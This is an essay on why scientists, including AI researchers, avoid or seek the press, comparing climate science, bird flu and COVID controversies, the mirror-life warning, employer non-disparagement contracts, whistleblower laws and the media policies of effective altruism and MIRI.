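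Several climate scientists said that journalists had misrepresented their research or statements, and several were now cautious with the media for that reason. One said a popular foreign news outlet had edited an interview so that the answers seemed to respond to different questions. The researcher came across as evasive, and then received rude emails and threats against unborn children. The researcher's institution blacklisted the outlet.

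Other researchers avoided the media because of abuse from the public. Insulting emails and phone calls often followed a broadcast appearance, even when the program was accurate, and several researchers were discouraged from accepting television invitations because they expected more. Many had also left Twitter, now X, or avoided it because of the hostility there.

Their responses varied. Some wrote opinion pieces to push for action, while others thought such articles damaged the authority of science. One researcher kept posting about forestry after colleagues had given up, and muted the worst critics. Another thought scientists should be happy when people deny their findings, because it means the research matters. Several said controversy had inspired them to do more research.

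Scientists who avoided the media did not necessarily lose touch with policymakers. Most of the interviewees felt they could reach policymakers fairly easily, and one stayed off social media partly to protect relationships with them.

The study also suggests that pressure does not always make scientists sound less alarmed. Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough in the way that conservatives attacked NASA. But several of the Swedish researchers said that people had called them climate deniers because their results contradicted the mainstream view. One had found that an ecosystem was healthier than most experts believed, and did not publish the result, partly for fear that politicians would use it to justify overexploiting natural resources. The researcher's method was also flawed, which was itself a good reason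 not to publish.

Mendy and Karlsson did not report how many people they meant by "several," and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to be interviewed about them. The interviews are good evidence that misrepresentation and abuse make some researchers withdraw from the media, but they cannot show how common this is, even in Sweden.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Professional caution probably affects AI researchers too. Human extinction is about as dramatic a conclusion as a scientist can reach, and the evidence for it is an argument about future systems rather than a measurement. If that caution keeps some researchers quiet, it would be a mistake to blame sensational media coverage for their silence.

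Reticence is harder to recognize among AI researchers than among climate scientists. Climate scientists had a strong consensus that human activity was warming the planet, and they could compare their projections with tide gauge and satellite measurements. AI researchers disagree widely about catastrophic risk, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction against the outcome. A researcher who says little about catastrophe may be hiding a serious worry or may not have one. An anonymous survey is the closest thing to the secret ballot that Hansen's colleagues imagined. Comparing its answers with the same people's public statements would help distinguish doubt from reticence.

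Climate scientists also faced organized denial, most of which pushed them in one direction. An AI researcher can expect some colleagues to call a warning fearmongering and others to call reassurance complacent. Hostile coverage could therefore silence people on both sides, and it is not obvious which side it would silence more.

Finally, climate scientists who dislike interviews can contribute to the IPCC instead. The IPCC has assessed the evidence for decades, so governments have a source of expert opinion that does not depend on which scientists are willing to speak to the press. International expert assessments of AI are much newer, so the AI researchers who do speak to the press may have more influence.

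## What happened when pathogen research made headlines?

Like AI researchers, biologists who study dangerous microbes may attract lurid headlines if they warn the public, but their silence may mean people learn of a danger too late. In three well-known cases, some scientists did hold back, but they seldom gave sensational coverage as the reason. They were more often worried about political associations, abuse from strangers, disagreeing with powerful colleagues or helping terrorists.

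### Bird flu: where did the drama begin?

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed nearly 60 percent of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people.

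The conference newspaper quoted Fouchier saying that the new virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu and that this was "very bad news, indeed." In November he told the journal *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (Cohen, 2012, *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*). *The New York Times* called it a "doomsday virus." In December a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that journals remove key details from Fouchier's paper and from a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. On January 20, 2012, ABC News reported that all 40 ferrets exposed to Fouchier's virus through the air had died. The same day, Fouchier and 38 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work.

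At a public meeting in Washington on February 29, Fouchier gave a much milder account. He said the virus spread less well than seasonal flu and no ferret had died after catching it through the air. He criticized the press for suggesting that it would "spread like wildfire." The advisory board then reconsidered and supported publishing revised papers, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

In *Science versus Spin*, the risk communication consultant Sandman (2012) argues that blaming the media was unfair. He compiled a dated record of statements by Fouchier and others. Three science journalists covered the talk in Malta, and all three reported that the virus spread as easily as seasonal flu. They are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. Fouchier's own institution then published a question-and-answer page stating that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously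 thought," although nobody had tested the new virus on humans. Sandman's colleague Jody Lanard wrote to the press office and Fouchier in January to suggest a correction. Neither replied, and the sentence was still there in May.

It is less clear who was responsible for the claim that the ferrets died. Only one of the three reports from Malta mentioned deaths, and there is no recording of the talk. Fouchier later told a virology podcast that many quotations in the press were "simply wrong" and that he had presented the milder result in Malta. But Michael Imperiale, a member of the advisory board, said the original manuscript had led its readers to believe that airborne infection was lethal. Fouchier also left the reports of dead ferrets uncorrected for months.

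Sandman is a critic of Fouchier and admits to inferring his motives. Fouchier's message may also have changed less suddenly than Sandman suggests. *Killer flu virus threat over-hyped* (2011) reports that Fouchier was already telling the news agency AFP in December 2011 that the threat to biosecurity was "not as big as everybody thinks." But he was arguing that few people had the skill and facilities to recreate the virus, not that the virus was mild.

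The scientist and his press office seem to have started the drama, and journalists then added to it. Virology Blog took a similar view, noting that the advisory board's chairman had said he couldn't think of a scarier pathogen.

The scientists at the center of the dispute kept speaking publicly despite the coverage. Fouchier continued to give talks and interviews. Kawaoka first spoke publicly about his own study in January 2012, at the height of the controversy, and stressed that his virus had not killed any ferrets. Several other virologists and two members of the advisory board told Sandman privately that they were outraged at Fouchier, but hardly any scientists criticized him in public. Sandman attributes this to professional loyalty and to Fouchier having become a symbol of the freedom to publish. If he is right, the public got a misleading impression of what experts thought for reasons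 that had little to do with fear of journalists.

### Harassment during the pandemic

Scientists who discussed COVID-19 in public often had good experiences with journalists but terrible ones with the audience. In October 2021, *Nature* published a poll of 321 scientists who had discussed the pandemic in interviews or on social media. *Nature* found them through science media centres that connect journalists with researchers in Britain, Canada, Taiwan, New Zealand and Germany. It also approached academics in the United States and Brazil who had spoken to the media. The first figure below comes from HR Career's *Scientists report COVID backlash*, and the rest come from Times Higher Education's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* (2021).

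| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Personal attacks, at least occasionally | 81% |
| Emotional or psychological distress | More than 40% |
| Damage to reputation | 30% |
| Threats of physical or sexual violence | 22% |
| Death threats | 15% |
| Always or mostly positive experiences with the media | 85% |

Seven in ten respondents reported a negative consequence of speaking. If everyone answered both questions, at least 55 percent must have had both a negative consequence and mostly positive experiences with the media. Better journalism would not have solved the main problem for those people.

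Scientists who were attacked most often were also the most likely to say that the attacks greatly affected their willingness to give more interviews. This is some of the most direct evidence that public exposure deters scientists, but it concerns harassment, not sensational coverage. It also fits the suspicion that harassment explains some of the reluctance in the German survey on pandemic coverage.

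The poll doesn't show how common any of this was. BBC News' *Covid* notes that the respondents selected themselves and do not represent scientists in general. People who had received death threats had a strong reason to answer, while scientists who had avoided all publicity weren't eligible to take part. The poll also measured stated willingness rather than actual refusals.

Media coverage and harassment are hard to separate completely because coverage can set off harassment, and an accurate interview could do so as easily as a distorted one. Susan Michie, a behavioral scientist at University College London, told BBC News that online abuse was most intense after media appearances, especially those about masks, vaccination or limits on social mixing.

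Some scientists who were harassed stopped speaking in one setting but continued in another. Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool had written a favorable review of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. He changed his mind after finding that some of the data were untrustworthy, and received images of hanged war criminals and threats to his family. The abuse drove him off social media, but he described it to BBC News. In *Public backlash against science communicators*, an interview study, every participant knew or suspected that some scientists had censored themselves. Participants described scientists who had abandoned a contested research topic, declined particular interviews or left particular platforms, but they rarely described the silence as total or permanent. Several knew of people who had later returned. Others had noticed that the most visible scientists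 were those willing to put up with hostility. Policymakers who listen mainly to well-known scientists may therefore hear from a group that is unusually tolerant of abuse.

### The question of a laboratory origin

Some scientists say that their colleagues avoided discussing whether the coronavirus had come from a laboratory because Donald Trump and his allies had promoted the idea. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said in 2021 that the previous year's political climate had made many scientists hesitant to say they were open to a laboratory origin. His account appears in *Scientists battle over the ultimate origin story*, on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation.

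Alina Chan, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Broad Institute, gave a similar explanation that June. She told NBC News that people had not wanted to call publicly for an investigation because they feared being linked to Trump and becoming "a tool for racists." The Washington Times reported this as an admission of her own fear. In *Scientist Backing Probe Into Wuhan Lab*, the Daily Wire initially included Chan among the scientists who had held back, then issued a correction after she explained on social media that she had been talking about her peers. She had argued on Twitter throughout 2020 for considering a laboratory origin. An AI researcher who tries to explain colleagues' silence could easily be misreported in the same way.

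Scientists may also have stayed silent for reasons other than politics. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), many scientists quietly thought a laboratory leak was possible, but there was no real evidence for one at the time. An accomplished virologist told the magazine that it was not worth it to "take on the big guys," which suggests fear of senior colleagues. Some scientists could also have kept quiet because they had nothing useful to add.

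Scientists who did speak received abuse whatever position they took. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), Chan received hate mail from people who accused her of spreading a conspiracy theory and from others who thought she had not gone far enough. Some scientists also thought she was damaging the integrity of science. She later said she was not ashamed of her analysis. Danielle Anderson, an Australian virologist who had worked at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and criticized the lab-leak theory, received an email telling her to "eat a bat and die."

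Relman and Chan were well placed to know what colleagues said in private, but they were describing other people's motives. Nobody seems to have counted the scientists who held back. Neither Relman nor Chan blamed exaggerated reporting. The press may have strengthened the association with Trump by reporting his claims, but a scientist who feared that association would have feared it even if the coverage had been accurate.

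### A joint warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that work in some of their own fields could lead to a catastrophe by producing mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror images of the molecules in natural living things. Several of them had once hoped to create it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants and spread with few natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

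The warning took nearly three years to prepare. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces it to a dinner in February 2022, when Kevin Esvelt of MIT described his concerns to Relman. Relman consulted immunologists, ecologists and other specialists, hoping one of them would find a mistake. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the idea that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Later that year, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several research funders, so these officials did not have to rely on newspapers to learn what the scientists thought. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," said John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California.

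On December 12 the group released a short article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. The J. Craig Venter Institute's press release, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), described the threat as "not imminent" and gave an address for interview requests. The same day, McCarty and Moorhouse published *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, an explanation for general readers. Any reporter could check a dramatic quotation against the full analysis, which had been impossible with Fouchier's manuscript.

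Much of the coverage was alarming, as was the scientists' warning itself. In *The New York Times*, Zimmer (2024) called the warning "dire" and wrote that within a few decades scientists would be able to create a microbe that could cause an unstoppable pandemic. The scientists were slightly less firm, saying that the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quoted a skeptic, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin, who thought that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones.

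Headlines were still dramatic two years later. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), in the BBC's science magazine, had "before it's too late" in its headline, though the article gave experts' estimate of another 10 to 30 years. The phrase "very, very bad idea" was a quotation from Glass. The headline of Nield (2026), *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, went beyond the *Science* article, whose worst case was lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans." But Esvelt has said that the entire future of humanity is at stake, so the headline fairly described what at least one of the scientists fears.

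None of this seems to have deterred the best-known participants from speaking publicly. Glass has continued to give interviews, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have noticed the risks first. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two researchers explained why they had given up hopes of creating mirror life. Skeptics also kept speaking. Ellington told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to the human race, and Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued publicly that creating a mirror organism was far beyond present-day science.

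The warning also influenced institutions. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders ruled out paying for attempts to create mirror life and that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, although major scientific bodies had not imposed one. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). A scientific advisory board to the United Nations issued a brief on the risks in March 2026. Some of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Governments have been slower to act. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that, as of July 2026, governments had not set out policies or plans for explaining the risk,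 and that few non-specialists had heard of it.

Scientists can therefore issue an alarming warning, get alarming headlines and keep speaking publicly. Signing as a group probably helped, since nobody had to face the publicity alone. But all 38 chose to sign, and no one seems to have surveyed the biologists who declined or who have since avoided the subject.

### Silence to avoid helping an attacker

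Biologists sometimes keep quiet because what they know is an information hazard. For this reason, the advisory board wanted details removed from the bird flu papers. Secrecy also made the dispute harder to settle, because few outsiders had read the manuscripts and those who had were reluctant to discuss them. Reporters could not look up whether the ferrets had died, and Fouchier's critics could not prove that he had changed his story. So a scientist with a dangerous result may be more exposed to misreporting than one who can publish the data.

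The mirror-life group considered this problem before going public, and their technical report acknowledged that drawing attention to a threat is not always wise. But they thought well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody warned them. Creating the bacteria was also still so difficult that the report would give little practical help to anyone who wanted to do harm. A count of the group's interviews before publication would have suggested that they had nothing to say about mirror life, even though they were investigating it.

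AI researchers have a similar reason to withhold some details, such as a reliable way to make a chatbot help design a weapon. But information hazards are a poor explanation for avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk altogether, because telling a newspaper that people could lose control of advanced AI doesn't tell anyone how to make that happen. Anyone surveying AI researchers should therefore ask whether they withheld a particular finding or avoided the whole subject.

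### Which lessons apply to AI?

The bird flu dispute is a warning to AI researchers to choose their words carefully. A researcher who calls a new system one of the most dangerous ever built will have trouble blaming reporters for repeating the claim, and one who finds an error in an article should correct it within days. Researchers' complaints about sensational coverage should also be checked against what they originally said, because a scientist under pressure has an incentive to blame the press.

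Harassment may deter AI researchers less than it deterred COVID-19 scientists. Much of the abuse of those scientists concerned vaccines, unproven drugs and restrictions on daily life, whereas most people who hear a warning about future AI have to do little in response. That could change if governments restricted popular AI products on researchers' advice. Political association is a more immediate concern, and Critch and Krueger listed it among the ways discussion of existential risk from AI could break down. AI researchers may avoid a position they privately find plausible because a politician or company they dislike has adopted it.

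AI researchers could easily copy much of the mirror-life group's method, including the joint signatures, the detailed report and the early briefings for governments, but they would have more trouble getting the same reception. The biologists asked colleagues not to create an organism that nobody had yet made and that had few foreseeable benefits, and they explicitly supported continued research on useful mirror-image molecules. AI researchers who want to stop the development of more powerful systems are asking some of their colleagues to give up their jobs, and can expect much stronger opposition even if newspapers report their views well.

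## What else keeps AI researchers quiet?

Employers' contracts have kept some AI researchers from speaking publicly, and there is much stronger evidence for this than for a similar effect from sensational coverage. Researchers may also fear what colleagues will think or worry about funding, and many say little about catastrophe because other dangers worry them more. But one movement with many members who worry about AI deliberately avoided journalists, largely because it expected them to get its ideas wrong.

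### Contracts and employers

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Piper wrote that even admitting the promise existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

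Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Six days after the Vox report, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from the agreements and promised not to cancel their equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the company had released everyone, because anyone still under the agreement could not say so.

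Such secrecy also makes employer restrictions hard to study. A former employee who turned down an interview because of the agreement could not have told the reporter why. In a survey, they might have ticked "lack of time" or "distrust of the media" instead.

Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left his research job at OpenAI in 2024, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" and that some of them feared retaliation. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks, to create anonymous ways to report concerns, and not to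 punish people who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed.

Four of the five signatories who still worked at an AI company withheld their names, compared with two of the eight who had left. The numbers are tiny, but fear of journalists would not explain the difference, since press coverage is no more accurate for former employees than for current ones. The signatories also gave an email address for press inquiries.

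Non-disparagement agreements restrict criticism of a company, so they don't stop anyone from discussing the dangers of AI in general. Ordinary media policies may matter more from day to day, for example if staff need a press officer to approve every interview. Nobody seems to have compared AI companies' policies. Loyalty can also keep researchers quiet without any rule, as Geoffrey Hinton implied when he said he had left Google so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

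California has since given some AI employees legal protection. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, as CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA* (2026) explains. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents may now report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law. But the danger must be that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not protect contractors. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue.

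A panel convened by the governor wanted California's AI safety law to protect whistleblowers who are contractors or other third parties, as well as employees. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that lawmakers bargained with the industry in the final weeks before the law passed, and that it is now hard for employees to qualify for protection.

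SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to journalists, so even an employee who trusts journalists has a good reason not to call one. If the law works, officials may hear from insiders who never speak to the press.

Congress was still considering similar protections when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the proposals in August 2026. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, which is a much lower bar than California's. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors.

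The best way to separate employers' influence from fear of the press is to follow the same people before and after they change jobs. Someone whose employer kept them quiet should speak more after leaving, while someone who fears being misquoted should stay about as quiet. The researchers who resigned publicly in 2026 are an obvious group to study, but they are not typical, because people often resign when their worries have grown.

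### Colleagues

David Krueger co-wrote the 2020 report that called sensational depictions of AI a deterrent to some academics. Three years later, he asked in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for *New Scientist*, why more experts weren't speaking up about the danger. He thought the main reasons were "cultural and historical."

Krueger says AI had gone through several cycles of hype and disappointment, and that by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower problems such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. According to Krueger, the researchers were often themselves ignorant of the arguments.

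He also admits that, before spending ten years in the field, he had assumed researchers must have good reasons not to worry. If other newcomers made the same assumption, each generation would have taken its elders' silence as reassurance, and the silence could have lasted for years even if press coverage had deterred no one. But this is one researcher's recollection, and he was arguing that his colleagues should take the danger more seriously.

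Sara Hooker's account of researchers who felt marginalized when they raised existential threats at a 2023 conference supports the same conclusion. They still discussed the subject, so her account is evidence of discomfort more than of silence. She couldn't have counted anyone who stayed quiet to avoid that discomfort.

Researchers who doubt the danger can feel pressure too. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that the constant talk of existential risk put social pressure on people who worked on present-day harms. Hundreds of experts had just signed a public statement warning of extinction, and Jernite was tempted to draft a reply, but he decided it was better for his mental health to get on with his work.

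Researchers who fear only journalists would likely still discuss AI risk in talks, papers and blog posts, while those who fear their colleagues would likely avoid the subject there as well as in newspapers. Comparing what the same people say in each setting would help distinguish the two fears, and it wouldn't require anyone's cooperation because most of the material is already public.

### Money and regulation

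AI research has lost much of its funding before, in periods known as "AI winters," after researchers promised more than they could deliver. Some researchers may worry that talk of catastrophe will cause another winter or lead to strict regulation. The evidence for this is weak, and the best of it is Yampolskiy's anecdote about senior researchers who worried that a paper on malevolent AI would hurt future funding.

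Funding can also encourage people to speak. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to fill in the AI Impacts survey, told VentureBeat that organizations warning of extinction raise money by convincing donors that the danger is real, while researchers like him raise it by convincing companies and government agencies that better AI will improve health care, the economy and national defense. He did not question anyone's sincerity. But if he is right about the incentives, a scientist who has just promised a funder better medicine has some reason not to tell a newspaper that the same research could end in disaster.

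Fear of regulation does not seem to have silenced the leading companies in 2023, when the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. Jernite suspected that companies gave such warnings because it helped them argue that they should write the rules themselves.

In a study of medical researchers, Kempner found scientists removing sensitive words from their grant applications, which journalists rarely read. Comparing AI researchers' proposals with their interviews could therefore be a way to measure the effect of funding. A researcher who mentions catastrophic risk only in interviews is probably worried about funders, while one who mentions it only in proposals is probably worried about the press.

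### Avoiding the press on purpose

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider advanced AI one of the world's greatest dangers. For years its central organization, the Centre for Effective Altruism, was wary of mass media. Vaughan (2017) explained why in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. Ideas lose accuracy as people pass them on, and they lose more in a political argument on Twitter than in a long conversation, where the speaker has room for detail and can correct misunderstandings.

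Vaughan's main example was "earning to give," taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. Supporters had written at length about when this was a good idea, but the press ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan thought people who saw only the crude version might reject ideas they would have liked if they had understood them. The organization turned to books, podcasts and in-person meetings. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* likewise says that a concern for accuracy "pulls away from spreading ideas through mass media."

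The expectation of bad coverage clearly drove this policy, but the main problem was simplification. Less sensational journalism would have solved only part of it, because a sober 600-word article has no more room for detail than a lurid one. Vaughan was also worried about what would happen to the movement's ideas, whereas scientists who fear being misquoted are usually worried about their own reputations.

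Some members had more personal reasons to avoid reporters. Arepo (2022) criticized the policy in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, a post on the movement's online forum, and dozens of readers responded. One of them, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the past ten years regretted it, because journalists had twisted their words. He advised people not to talk to the media unless they were willing to put a lot of effort into it. When another reader doubted that things were so bad, he accepted that he might have heard more about the interviews that went wrong.

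One reader in Berlin stopped talking to journalists after a reporter came to the local group's meetings, seemed sincerely interested, and then wrote an article that made fun of the group. Few published accounts show so clearly that coverage deterred someone from speaking to the press. But the cause was ridicule rather than sensationalism, and the reader had also had good experiences with journalists, one of whom later joined the movement.

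Another reader told a reporter in Seattle that malaria nets were more important than opera outreach. The reporter quoted her accurately, but she felt she sounded stupid. Two others who had seen the article told her that the movement came across reasonably well, so researchers may sometimes judge coverage of themselves more harshly than the audience does. One of those two had appeared on a radio program in 2018 and considered the coverage fair to positive. Another reader did not regret being featured in a 2016 article.

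Few of these interviews seem to have been about AI, and people with a grievance are more likely to join a discussion about journalists. The discussion is good evidence that bad coverage has made some people refuse interviews, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many.

A single refusal can have several causes. Arepo describes how people at a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool, England, turned away a reporter from *The Economist* at the door. Arepo originally blamed the Centre for Effective Altruism's policy, but the friend who had advised against the visit replied that she had relied mostly on her own experience of journalists. She was also exhausted from running retreats in a full building and worried that publicity would attract freeloaders.

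Arepo argued that avoiding the press had made coverage of the movement worse, because its critics kept giving interviews. The organization's new head of communications agreed with many of Arepo's points and planned to work with journalists much more. Not everyone became more open to the press. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a later post, argued for using social media but still expressed sympathy for the doubts about mass media.

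### MIRI changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, made a much sharper change. It is one of the oldest organizations concerned with AI risk, and for most of its history it focused on technical research. It now seeks publicity to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems.

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon gives two main reasons why MIRI sought more publicity. Its leaders had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time, and the release of ChatGPT had made people, including policymakers, more willing to discuss extinction. Bourgon thought the quality of discussion had greatly improved, which could include press coverage, but he did not cite better treatment by journalists as a reason. MIRI made this change even though alarming articles about AI had become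 far more common by then, as Ryazanov and colleagues found.

Before the change, MIRI also had few people who could give interviews. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that one employee had done most of its communications work alone since 2014. In 2023, journalists wanted more interviews than MIRI could give, especially with Yudkowsky. A reporter who got no answer that year might have mistaken a staff shortage for hostility to the press. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced several new appointments, including a manager for communications and media.

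In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI complained that many people who knew about the danger had "largely kept silent about it over the years" or discussed it only with insiders. MIRI did not explain why. It also accused other organizations of agreeing with it in private but giving the public a weaker message to build political coalitions. If that is true, those organizations are being cautious in order to influence politicians. MIRI decided to be blunt and accepted that some people might stop inviting it to speak.

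### What safety researchers regret

Interviews from the same period suggest that few safety researchers saw avoiding the press as their field's biggest mistake. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 people for the research organization FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked each of them what the AI safety community had got wrong. Nine said it relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments, which was the most common complaint. Eight thought it was too insular, six criticized how it communicated with the wider world, and three thought it had underestimated what the public and governments could do.

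Those who discussed the neglect of the public and government gave reasons other than press coverage. Jamie Bernardi mentioned a mistrust of governments, a dislike of "consensus views" and too little faith that people could cooperate. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that researchers enjoyed technical work and so had convinced themselves the world needed it.

The interviewees disagreed about how dramatic the message should be. Four thought some advocates put people off with extreme or weird views. Krueger instead thought the community was too scared of sensational language such as "AI might take over." He said such language got attention and communicated the danger clearly. His two positions are compatible, because the same phrase could interest the public and embarrass academics.

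McLean did not ask specifically about journalists, and each of his figures counts only the people who happened to raise that subject. Everyone he interviewed took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. Still, the interviews show that people who worked on AI risk could give long lists of reasons for their field's isolation without mentioning bad coverage.

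### Researchers with other worries

Many AI researchers, including some who don't avoid reporters, say little about catastrophic risk because they don't think it is the most important danger. Dietterich told VentureBeat that the greatest risk from computers was cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Hooker wanted more attention paid to the faults of systems that millions of people already use. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had not yet seen evidence of existential risk that he found highly credible.

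In *Existential Risk?*, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He cited the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who believed that a "large, quiet majority" in AI were busy building useful software and did not share the fears of a loud minority. By contrast, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and organized the extinction statement, said many people in AI were worried in private and called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

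Both men could be right, since a large field can include many skeptics and many worried researchers who stay quiet. Neither estimated how many of each there are. Without an anonymous survey of what researchers believe, a study of silence couldn't distinguish people who are afraid to speak from people who have nothing alarming to say.

### When the causes combine

Lurid coverage could silence even researchers who don't fear journalists. If enough articles about AI risk carry a picture of the Terminator, academics may come to see the subject as unserious, and a young researcher may avoid it to protect their reputation. That researcher would truthfully give colleagues as the reason, not the press. Krueger's history suggests that the stigma also came from the several rounds of failed promises researchers had already lived through.

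A strict contract also makes a misquotation more expensive. Suppose a former employee with $2 million in equity thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a reporter will turn a general remark about safety into criticism of the company. If the company would cancel the equity in response, the interview has an expected cost of $100,000. A professor with a permanent job and the same chance of being misquoted risks only brief embarrassment.

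Funders can impose their view of the press on other organizations. Arepo had heard of at least one group that missed out on funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism partly because it seemed too accommodating to the media. This is hearsay, but a group in that position might avoid journalists even if it expected excellent coverage.

When causes combine like this, it can be impossible to say what share of the silence is due to each. For example, 100 researchers might stay quiet because they fear that a reporter will misquote them and that their employer will punish them for it. Either more accurate reporting or more tolerant employers would persuade all 100 to speak, so the press and the employers would each be responsible for all of the silence.

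An experiment could still show which changes would help by randomly offering researchers an ordinary interview, one in which they approve their quotations, an anonymous one, or one with both protections. If many more accept when they can approve their quotations, they were probably afraid of misquotation. If anonymity makes the bigger difference, they were probably more worried about employers, colleagues or funders identifying them, although anonymity also makes a misquotation less embarrassing. Researchers who decline even with both protections may be busy, or may not think the subject deserves an interview.

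## Has more coverage brought more AI researchers forward?

Public warnings from AI researchers have multiplied as dramatic coverage has become more common. Articles with language about danger became several times more frequent after ChatGPT's launch, and by 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter about losing control of the technology. Coverage clearly hasn't silenced the field, but it may still have deterred some researchers. Advances in AI gave researchers more to warn about over the same years, which could have hidden the effect.

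### From a closed conference to a public statement

The Future of Life Institute kept journalists out of the Puerto Rico conference that preceded its 2015 open letter. It wanted "candid and constructive discussions," according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. One session was about whether an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, was science or fiction.

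The organizers evidently expected people to speak more freely without reporters, and they decided to exclude them before the dramatic headlines about the letter appeared. But the confidentiality rule applied to everyone, so it also protected employees from their employers and professors from colleagues who weren't there. Little of what people had prepared to say stayed private, since the institute later posted files from 13 of the 17 scheduled talks.

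Eight years later, at least seven of the 11 members of the conference's scientific organizing committee signed a much blunter public warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Published in May 2023, the one-sentence statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the heads of three leading AI companies had signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and other experts.

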